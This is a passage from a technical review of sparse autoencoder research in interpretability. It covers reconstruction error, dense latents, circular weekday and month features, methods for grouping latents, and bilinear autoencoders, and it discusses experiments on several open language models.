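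Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error does affect later layers. But this doesn't show that the model stores a feature in that error, because if the SAE distorts features it has already learned, correcting the distortion will also improve the predictions.

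The size of what an SAE leaves out doesn't always indicate how much it matters to the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on activations after a linearly predictable component was removed. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE built around the part of the activation that affects predictions. The part it leaves out is orthogonal to the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive, and removing that part makes the model's predictions better than they were with the original activations.

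### Nonlinear error is not the same as nonlinear features

A feature stored along a single direction can produce nonlinear error. Suppose its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the SAE has a latent that points in the right direction but switches on only above 0.5. JumpReLU SAEs, such as those for the Gemma models, have thresholds like this. The error equals the feature's strength below 0.5 and is zero above it. The best linear map explains only 20% of this error. The other 80% counts as nonlinear, although the model's representation is linear.

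A nonlinear feature can also produce linear error, depending on how the SAE fails. If an SAE doesn't reconstruct the plane containing the weekday circle, its error is the component of the activation in that plane. This is a linear function of the activation, so the whole circle counts as linear error. If an SAE instead reconstructs only the first decimal place of the packed number t, its error is the remaining decimal places. A linear map can barely predict these from the activation, so they count mostly as nonlinear error.

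Engels and colleagues attribute an SAE's error to three sources: features it hasn't learned, mistakes it makes with features it has learned, and a dense component, meaning anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The dense component could be noise or nonlinear features. Engels and colleagues don't equate nonlinear error with nonlinear features, because they suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes and that the dense component mostly ends up in the linear error.

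They tested this on artificial activations, using an SAE's own reconstructions so that they knew every feature. They hid some of the latents to imitate unlearned features, and added random noise either to the activations, to imitate the dense component, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes. The estimated nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the output and only 0.14 with the noise in the activations, which supports their reading. However, the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. The test also leaves open where a structured nonlinear feature would show up, because random noise is a poor substitute for one.

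The SAE's mistakes could come from its encoder, which chooses the active latents in one pass. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but chose the latents with gradient pursuit, an iterative method. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the limits of a one-pass encoder (the amortisation gap) explain little of it. However, gradient pursuit had to use the same directions and number of active latents. If an activation contains more features than the SAE may use, any encoder has to drop some, and which ones it drops depends nonlinearly on the other features. The nonlinear error did shrink in SAEs with more active latents, as it would if dropped features caused it, but extra latents would also reduce error from most other causes.

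### Rare features and curvature

Later work gives some support to the idea that linear error consists largely of unlearned features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using only medical text. On such text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones. Their error was smaller and less linearly predictable, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. One would expect this if the general-purpose SAEs lacked latents for rare medical features that the medical SAEs had learned.

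Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, offer an explanation of the floor that is more closely related to nonlinear features. They analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of the two Gemma 2 models and estimated the curvature of the activations at each layer. Widening the SAE helped less in layers with more curvature. Six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor, and among these, the more curved layers of each model also had higher floors.

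They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAE got wider. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. It explained 51% of the variation in that error by itself, compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

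Curvature, however, creates a floor only when a manifold bends through more dimensions than the SAE has active latents. Four latents can rebuild a circle exactly, because it bends through only two dimensions. The estimates for Gemma also may not measure the curvature of individual concepts. Zaher and colleagues compared how well a flat patch fits each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and its 200 nearest. A layer with many ordinary sparse features might look curved by this measure, since a larger neighbourhood contains more combinations of features. They leave open whether the floor would remain with an SAE of unlimited width.

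### Dense latents

A third explanation is that some features are active nearly all the time. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, so a direction that stores this position is active on every token. An SAE limited to about 60 active latents per token can use only a few of them for such features, and has to leave the remaining features in its reconstruction error.

SAEs learn some dense latents, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers used to suspect that these latents were an accident of training. Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number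 of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each sign of the same quantity. Some pairs track position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Others track which of the text's topics is under discussion, or the first letter of the next word. One pair in the final layer tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it made the predictions less uncertain. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

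The individual latents may also be somewhat arbitrary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct a component that lies along a single direction. For example, two latents tilted to opposite sides of the direction can add up to it, whatever the angle. Interpreting the subspace that dense latents span is therefore safer than interpreting each latent.

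Each of these pairs describes a quantity along a line, so the features are linear even though they aren't sparse. If much of the error floor consists of similar features, it is evidence against the sparsity assumption but little evidence about linearity. This explanation is still tentative. Dense latents are the dense structure that SAEs captured, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure how much of the error comes from dense structure that SAEs missed. Their retraining experiment also used the final layer, where dense latents are more common, while the constant nonlinear error appeared in the middle layers.

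### Looking for a missed feature in the error

If a nonlinear probe can recover a feature from an SAE's error vectors, that is only weak evidence that the SAE missed the feature. Suppose an SAE returned every activation at 90% of its length. The error would be the same activation at 10% of its length, so a probe could recover every variable from it even though the SAE had missed nothing. Comparing probes trained on the activations with probes trained on the reconstructions avoids this problem.

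The curved features that Bhalla and colleagues examined do not seem to be in the error, since their SAEs reconstructed them. Any nonlinear feature that is in the error is more likely to be rare, or to account for very little of the variance. Such a feature could still affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on concept vectors in which they swapped a component with only 6 to 7% of the variance for another concept's. This put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remaining 93% or so did this in only 5%.

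## Finding multi-dimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents

When an SAE breaks a feature into pieces, the pieces are still in its dictionary. One way to find such features without labels is to train an ordinary SAE, look for groups of latents that jointly represent one object, and study each group as a whole. This requires a rule for forming groups and a test of whether a group is one feature or several. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed both in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which reported the weekday circle.

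### When a feature can be split

Take a feature f that gives a vector of several numbers whenever it is active. Rotate and shift this vector, f → Rf + c, and divide the new coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c meets either of two conditions:

1. It is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Knowing a then tells you nothing about b.
2. It is a mixture, meaning that p(a, b) = w·q(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·r(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. A share w of the points have b equal to exactly zero, and the rest lie elsewhere.

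Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all directions v and shifts c.

M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around some line, where ε, set to 0.1, controls the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

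Both scores are necessary. One artificial feature was clearly not a mixture, with an M of only 0.08, but its S of 0.12 bits meant it was close to being two independent features. An artificial feature built to be irreducible had an S of 2.68 bits and an M of 0.18. Engels and colleagues compute the scores only for two-dimensional point clouds, where they can try 1,000 rotation angles and find the best band by gradient descent.

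### From latents to candidate features

SAEs tend to tile a two-dimensional feature with many latents, as Michaud and colleagues found for a single circle. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions, and this similarity is what the method of Engels and colleagues looks for:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, and cluster the latents by it.
2. For each cluster, run many activations through the SAE, set all latents outside the cluster to zero, and rebuild. Ignore inputs on which no latent in the cluster is active.
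3. Project the rebuilt vectors onto pairs of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Compute the two scores for each projection, or look at the plots.

The simplest version of the first step links any two latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. For example, if seven weekday latents are spaced evenly around a circle, adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 links each latent to its two neighbours, joining all seven in a ring. Monday and Thursday therefore end up in the same cluster even though their cosine similarity is −0.90.

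The method depends on the SAE tiling the circle with many latents, so that neighboring ones point in similar directions. If an SAE instead reconstructed the circle from four latents along the positive and negative axes, the cosine similarity between any two would be 0 or −1, and the method would not link them. The feature would be harder to find in an SAE that represents it more compactly.

Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, using an SAE with 64 latents and points on two circles in perpendicular planes. Clustering sorted the latents by plane and recovered both circles almost exactly.

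### Weekdays, months and years

For GPT-2 small, they divided the roughly 25,000 latents of a layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye. Three of these clusters contained circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. The first principal component mostly measured intensity, and the circles appeared in later components. Since each circle's radius grows with intensity, the shape is closer to a cone, which fits Olah's description of a circular feature as a family of rays.

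In its clearest plane, the weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 1.95 bits and 0.29. The weekday cluster is a less clear case than it looks when plotted, since nearly half its points fit into one narrow band. But it scored better on both measures than the projections of a typical cluster.

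When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by S·(1 − M), averaged over several planes, the weekday cluster came 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th. The month cluster fell to 105th when they combined S and M in another way. They had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking mainly checks that the scores agree with human judgement. It doesn't show what the other high-scoring clusters represent.

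For Mistral 7B, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents each on three layers. They clustered the layer 8 latents by linking each to its two nearest neighbours and dropping links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. The days of the week and the months again formed circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other interpretable feature that was clearly irreducible.

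That is a small number for thousands of clusters. Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may be few multi-dimensional features. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the models use the circles?

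Engels and colleagues tested this with a task in which the position on the circle matters. They used 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so a model can have the circular features without being able to do this arithmetic. Mistral gave 19 wrong answers on months, and 17 of them were exactly one month too early.

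The intervention replaces the activation at the weekday or month token. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to predict (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's or month's angle on an evenly spaced circle. To change Monday into Thursday, they took the average activation over all prompts and moved it, within the plane found by the probe, to Thursday's place on the circle. Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, this copies nothing from a Thursday prompt, and it erases everything outside the plane that was specific to the original prompt. If the model then answers as though the prompt had said Thursday, the two coordinates were enough to specify the day.

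They ran 294 such interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. It usually had more effect than replacing only the top five components, probably because the other components still held some information about the original day. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

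This plane came from a probe trained with labels, and the plane found by clustering SAE latents did nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe plane left the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average, and the SAE plane left it ahead by 2.01. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and these gaps correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 and 7 to 1. At layer 6, the same probe plane had no useful effect, while the same SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32. The SAE plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses, though this comparison covers only one feature in one model.

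The interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they do the arithmetic by moving around it. Engels and colleagues thought the models might, because the answer also formed a circle at layer 25 of Mistral after the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that the starting day and the number of days could explain.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 at layer 18, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Copying from month questions into addition prompts made the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time. A circle for the answer became reliably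 detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. This model therefore represents the input and output on circles but uses ordinary numbers for the step between them.

### A ring or seven separate points

The tests so far don't show whether the space between the seven days' points in the plane means anything. To check, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

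Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that paired each weekday with 22 clock times. The times shifted the weekday's position in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

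They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway towards the next day. This barely changed the hour the model predicted. A shift of the same length along the part of the early–late difference that lay outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. The model represents and uses the time of day, but not as a position on the weekday circle.

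Moving around the circle at a constant speed also had uneven effects. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The same seven regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like spokes. At layer 28 the response was smoother, but layers that late mostly represent the coming output, so a smooth response there could be a blend of two answers rather than a meaningful time between two days. In ordinary web text, too, the weekdays formed seven clusters with little in the gaps. (All these texts ended in the name of a day, so they couldn't have revealed a word like "weekend" in a gap.)

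These results weaken the claim that weekdays form a continuous manifold in this model, and make it less clear that weekdays are a multi-dimensional feature. Seven perfectly straight spokes are a mixture under a literal reading of the definition, because a seventh of the points lie exactly on one line. Real spokes have some width, so whether they count as a mixture depends on how much width one allows.

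Peng and colleagues raise a related doubt about what a plotted circle shows. They selected twelve latents for months from an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on a text-embedding model. Plotting only the activation strengths of these latents, without their decoder directions, reproduced the geometry of the calendar. A circle can therefore come from ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to be active on related inputs. But tiling would give the same pattern, so the plot doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence does establish that the weekdays share a plane and that the models read the day from it.

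### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their patterns of activity, arguing that decoder directions are the wrong basis for grouping. An SAE that captures a manifold compactly may use nearly perpendicular latents, and one that tiles the manifold may have latents for distant regions that point in unrelated directions.

Simply counting how often two latents are active together has two problems. A latent that is active on most tokens will overlap with everything. And two latents may overlap only because each tends to accompany a third. To separate direct from indirect relationships, Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model. They first discard the strengths and record only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = +1) or off (sᵢ = −1). They then fit

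p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the relationship that remains between i and j once the states of all the other latents are fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is zero, then knowing whether j is on doesn't help to predict i. Otherwise, switching j on multiplies the odds that i is on by e^(4Jᵢⱼ), so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies them by about 7, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.

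A positive coupling means two latents tend to be active together, as they would if both were needed to rebuild every point of a manifold. A negative coupling means they exclude each other, like latents for Tuesday and Saturday. Either can be a sign that two latents belong to the same object, so Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign. They use the Louvain method, which looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. They keep a group only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its codes.

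The signs of the couplings then suggest how the SAE represents the manifold. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates compact capture. A large group with mostly negative couplings indicates that each latent covers a different part of the manifold, while a large group with mixed signs indicates dilution, with many overlapping latents. Group size matters because even a compact code can have mixed signs. For example, if four latents pointing north, south, east and west reconstruct a circle, the north and east latents are often active together, but the east and west latents never are.

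On 48 artificial manifolds, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds when the SAE could use roughly 8 to 16 latents at a time. The SAE captured individual manifolds best with about four, so grouping can work even on SAEs that have split the manifolds up.

Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare latents. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in a thousand, they will be active together on about one token in a million. In a sample of a million tokens, a pair that never overlaps could therefore be either mutually exclusive or unrelated. If a rare concept's manifold is divided among latents that do not overlap, the couplings between them could be almost undetectable unless the sample is very large or contains many texts about that concept.

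### A comparison on three concepts

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents: the cosine of their decoder directions, the probability that one is active given that the other is, the correlation between their activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (which compares how often they are active together with how often they would be by chance), and the Ising coupling. They tested the measures on Llama 3.1 8B with three known concepts (colours, days and temperature). They used labels to choose three latents for each concept, then checked whether each measure was high between latents for the same concept and low between latents for different concepts.

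Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly. They did about equally well, but conditional co-activation is much simpler to compute. Decoder cosine and the correlation of strengths failed to recover the groups. This is evidence against relying on cosine similarity, but the test has only nine latents and 36 pairs.

The failure of cosine similarity is consistent with the earlier success in GPT-2 and Mistral. Suppose the three latents for days had the directions of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. On an evenly spaced circle, all their cosines would be negative (−0.22, −0.22 and −0.90), so they would look unrelated. The clustering method of Engels and colleagues could still join them through the latents for Tuesday and Thursday, which a test with three latents per concept leaves out.

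*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) had earlier grouped latents by activity too, but more coarsely, counting two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Over a passage that long, latents can be grouped together because they share a topic, even if they don't describe positions on the same manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran their full procedure, without labels, on an SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a previously undescribed manifold that orders scientific texts by the uncertainty they express (measurement error and imprecision). Grouping is meant to find concepts that no one has looked for, and this is the best example so far. But the interpretation is based on where texts fall along the manifold. The steering experiments covered temperature, age, years, colours and days,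 but not the new manifold, so whether later layers use it is unknown.

Once a group is known, researchers can display its shape in more than one way. Engels and colleagues rebuilt activations from the group's latents alone. Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions. This makes sense if the group is incomplete, because a few directions can span the right plane even when other latents are missing from the group.

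### Is a group one object?

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked instead for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shapes a model would produce if it stored probabilities for several alternatives. Levinson sorted the decoder directions of a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B into groups that each lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, and 13 of the groups looked promising.

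Levinson's main test is whether a point's position in the triangle predicts the next token better than any single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of inputs, and none of three randomly formed groups did. This is evidence that the groups aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they store probabilities, because three latents that each detect one category would also predict better together than any one alone, at least near the corners of the triangle.

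The group with the best overall evidence seemed to track grammatical person (first, second or third). It passed the prediction test and had the highest score in Levinson's steering experiments, 0.42, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. However, it passed the prediction test only on inputs near the corners. On inputs in the interior, where a real mixture of probabilities should matter most, the best single latent predicted better than the group.

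### Limits of grouping after training

None of these methods can recover a variable that the SAE dropped. Because a group of latents spans a linear subspace, grouping can at best find the subspace in which a strictly nonlinear variable is mixed with others.

Latents with several roles also blur the groups. A latent that responds to "March" both as a month and as a verb is coupled to two sets of latents, but the Louvain method must put it in one of them. Dilution makes this worse because it doesn't produce well-separated groups. Bhalla and colleagues, who found dilution in real SAEs, call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution".

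Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured how well SAE latents capture features, alone and in groups, using artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds. Single latents explained 36% of the variance in the features they matched best. Grouping latents by partial correlation, which, like the Ising model, is meant to remove indirect relationships, raised this to 65%. When the features tended to occur together, the partial-correlation figure fell to 59%, and the figure for a second grouping method fell from 60% to 41%. Latents from different features that often occur together are easy to mistake for parts of one feature. They also tried Ising-style grouping on SAEs trained on real vision models, "without great success".

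An alternative is to build the groups into the autoencoder. The block-sparse featurizers of *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) divide the latents into small blocks and limit the number of active blocks, so a block counts once however many of its latents are active. The length of a block's code represents how strongly a concept is present, and its direction represents where on the manifold the input lies. In the artificial test, this design explained 77% of the variance whether or not features tended to co-occur, although Jerpelea and Ananthram had chosen the size and number of active blocks to suit the data. Some manifolds were still split between two blocks.

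## Autoencoders whose latents are nonlinear

Each latent of an ordinary SAE depends on one weighted sum of the activation's components. An autoencoder could instead let its latents compute nonlinear functions, so that a single latent might compute the radius in the two-circle example or the angle on the weekday circle. But if those functions are unrestricted, the data can't determine which features to learn, because many sets of features fit equally well.

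### Why unrestricted functions don't work

Suppose a dataset lists the heights and weights of many adults. We can describe each person by two factors, their height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. These factors are independent, since people of every height are spread evenly over the weight percentiles for that height, and together they determine both measurements exactly. The same is true if we instead use each person's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. Neither pair of factors needs to have anything to do with the genes and diets that produced the measurements.

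Independent component analysis recovers independent factors from their mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be nonlinear, a construction like this one exists for practically any data, in any number of dimensions. With linear mixing, the independent factors are unique up to their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

Uniqueness in the nonlinear case requires extra information, such as when each data point was recorded, or extra assumptions. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use an assumption about which factors affect which observed variables. They describe these effects with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which variable i changes with factor j. Among all models that fit the data, they prefer one whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero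 entries.

For example, let x₁ depend on factors 1 and 2, x₂ on factors 2 and 3, and x₃ on factors 1 and 3. Only factor 2 affects both x₁ and x₂, which is enough to separate it from the others. The other two pairs of variables separate factors 1 and 3 in the same way. If all three variables depended on all three factors, comparing them would not separate any of the factors. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, a model with varied dependencies like those in the example recovers every factor, up to its label and an invertible change of scale.

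The two descriptions of height and weight each have three of the four possible dependencies, so we can't choose between them by counting dependencies. One of the further conditions excludes this case by requiring, roughly, that real dependencies don't cancel out across the whole dataset. If the first pair were the true factors, changing someone's height percentile among people of the same weight would alter both true factors, and their effects on weight would have to cancel exactly for everyone.

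Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial datasets and on images. On one set of rendered 3D shapes, penalising the Jacobian raised a standard measure of how well the factors are separated from 0.48 to 0.58, while penalising the latents, as an SAE does, left it at 0.48. The theorem doesn't carry over easily to the residual stream. It requires the observed variables to determine the factors, so there can't be more freely varying factors than dimensions, but in superposition there are. It also assumes that different coordinates depend on different factors, whereas a direction in the residual stream usually involves nearly every coordinate. Farnik and others (2025) used a Jacobian penalty with language models to simplify the connections between the SAE latents on either side of an MLP, but those latents are still linear.

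### Latents that measure squared distance

A simpler remedy is to allow only one kind of nonlinear function. Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, applied to a language model, use latents of the form

z = xᵀWx = Σ W_ab·x_a·x_b,

where the sum runs over all pairs of coordinates a and b. So a latent is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, and the matrix W holds the weights.

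To see what such a latent can do, take two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1 and set W = uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Then

z = (u·x)² + (v·x)²,

which is the squared distance from the origin in the plane of u and v. In the two-circle example, this latent separates the two answers by itself. On a weekday circle of radius 1, it equals 1 for all seven days and about 0 when the text mentions no day. It therefore detects that a weekday is present but doesn't tell which one. To find out, a researcher projects the activation onto the plane. The plane can be read from W without running the model on any text, because it is spanned by the eigenvectors of W with nonzero eigenvalues. The number of these is the rank of W, here 2.

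A quadratic latent can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same products. If a model stored "hot" as +1 and "cold" as −1 along one line, the latent (w·x)² would equal 1 for both. If it stored the months evenly spaced around a circle, no quadratic latent computed only from the circle's plane could tell January from July, which is opposite it. Latents computed from the whole activation lose less, because only the activation's overall sign disappears. If every activation contains the same nonzero amount of some direction a, then the latent (a·x)(u·x) is proportional to u·x, so it still distinguishes positive from negative values of u·x.

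Ignoring the sign can also be useful when a model stores "extreme" as a large positive or negative value of w·x, because (w·x)² detects this directly, whereas a linear probe can miss it.

### Rebuilding products instead of activations

An SAE's decoder rebuilds x. A bilinear autoencoder instead rebuilds X = xxᵀ, the table of all products of two coordinates. For x = (0.6, 0.8), the table contains 0.36, 0.64 and, twice, 0.48. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents' own matrices,

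X̂ = Σ zᵢWᵢ,

and each zᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the entries of X. So although the latents are quadratic in x, the autoencoder is linear in X, which makes it much easier to analyse than a general nonlinear network.

The table is large. An activation with 1,024 dimensions has over a million products. The training procedure avoids writing them out by computing the error as

‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

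where Kᵢⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries of Wᵢ and Wⱼ.

Because the table has far more entries than the autoencoder has latents, the autoencoder can't copy its input. An SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input if nothing made its code sparse. Bilinear autoencoders still have a sparsity penalty, which encourages each latent to be strong on a few tokens and weak on the rest. The penalty doesn't depend on the latent's overall scale, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking every value. There is no hard cutoff, so latents are rarely exactly zero.

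Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compare three variants, which differ in the matrices they allow:

| Variant | Matrix of one latent | Boundary between high and low values |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | wwᵀ for one direction w | Two parallel flat surfaces, one on each side of the origin |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few such terms | An ellipsoid or a hyperboloid in a few dimensions |
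| Quadratic | A weighted sum of any number of terms | Any surface of these kinds, in many dimensions |

The distance latent above is composite, with a circle as its boundary. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives (u·x)² − (v·x)², whose boundaries are hyperbolas. This latent is positive when the u component is larger and negative when the v component is larger. The composite latents draw on a shared list of 16,384 terms and use about 16 each on average. (In the code each basic term is a product of two readings, (l·x)(r·x), so even an atomic latent can have rank 2.)

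Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic latents are far more selective than linear ones when both use the same threshold. For random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds 0.5 about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. The shared threshold causes this gap, because (w·x)² exceeds 0.5 only when |w·x| exceeds about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.25 for the square, the quadratic latent would be active exactly twice as often as the linear one.

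### What they found in Qwen

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba with 1,024-dimensional activations. Each took about 15 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. In every layer they tested, the quadratic variant had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. Results were similar on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

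They take this as evidence that language models contain a lot of multi-dimensional structure. Part of the ranking is built in, though, because each variant can do everything the stricter one can and more. The bilinear autoencoders also had lower error in X than a TopK SAE in most layers, but the SAE wasn't trained to reduce that error and could use only 32 latents at a time.

At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well. Many needed only one, and a long tail needed more than five. Almost all latents of the quadratic variant had high rank. Low-dimensional latents therefore appeared only when the training procedure required them, so their number is weak evidence of how many low-dimensional features the model has.

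An interactive viewer plots the tokens for each composite latent in its three most important dimensions. One latent responds to years, which spread out along lines or a cone. Another responds to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens that make up "U.S.". A third places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A fourth is positive on "for" in "for example" and "for instance", and negative on "for" elsewhere. Several of these latents form groups of clusters rather than smooth curves. In a small sample that Dooms and colleagues chose without regard to appearance, some latents were mainly linear and the rest looked more like clusters.

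Dooms and Gauderis's 2025 study of the older Qwen3-0.6B looked for curved shapes more directly. They trained rank-1 latents and passed them through a narrow linear layer, which pushed related latents to share space. They then combined up to ten strongly interacting latents into one matrix and projected activations onto its three main eigenvectors. They inspected about 50 candidates and judged that roughly half had some nonlinear structure as well as straight directions. The clearest included an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different uses of "new".

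In both studies the autoencoder finds the subspace and a person judges its shape from plots, which can mislead because they favour points far from the origin. Dooms and Gauderis plotted only the quarter of inputs with the strongest activation. Keeping only the outermost quarter of the points in a structureless round cloud in a plane would leave a ring with an empty middle. The later viewer also samples distant points more heavily, so that the dense centre doesn't hide everything else. Selecting distant points can't put the digits in order or place "drug" among the addictions, so the arrangement of meanings is better evidence than the outline.

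Neither study tested whether the model uses what the latents represent, for example by removing a latent's subspace and observing the effect on the output. Both leave such causal tests to future work. The tests should be practical for composite latents, since each has a small linear subspace to remove or swap. Until someone runs them, the evidence for these latents is weaker than for the weekday plane, which Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral and Llama use.

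### Do different autoencoders agree?

Because a bilinear autoencoder is linear in X, its weights show exactly what it computes, and researchers can compare two autoencoders without any data. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Latents matched with their best counterparts agreed only 15 to 50%, but the subspace spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. In the 2025 study, changing only the random seed gave over 99% agreement on the whole reconstruction.

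Dooms and colleagues conclude that finding an interpretable decomposition matters more than finding the true one. The high figure is less impressive than it sounds. Without a sparsity penalty or a limit on rank, replacing the latents with any rotated mixture of themselves leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. Two runs of such an autoencoder should therefore find the same overall subspace, as two runs of principal component analysis would find the same leading subspace, but divide it up differently. This subspace also belongs to the table of products and is spanned by thousands of latents, so its stability doesn't mean that someone searching for a particular feature, such as years, would find the same small subspace for it in the next run.

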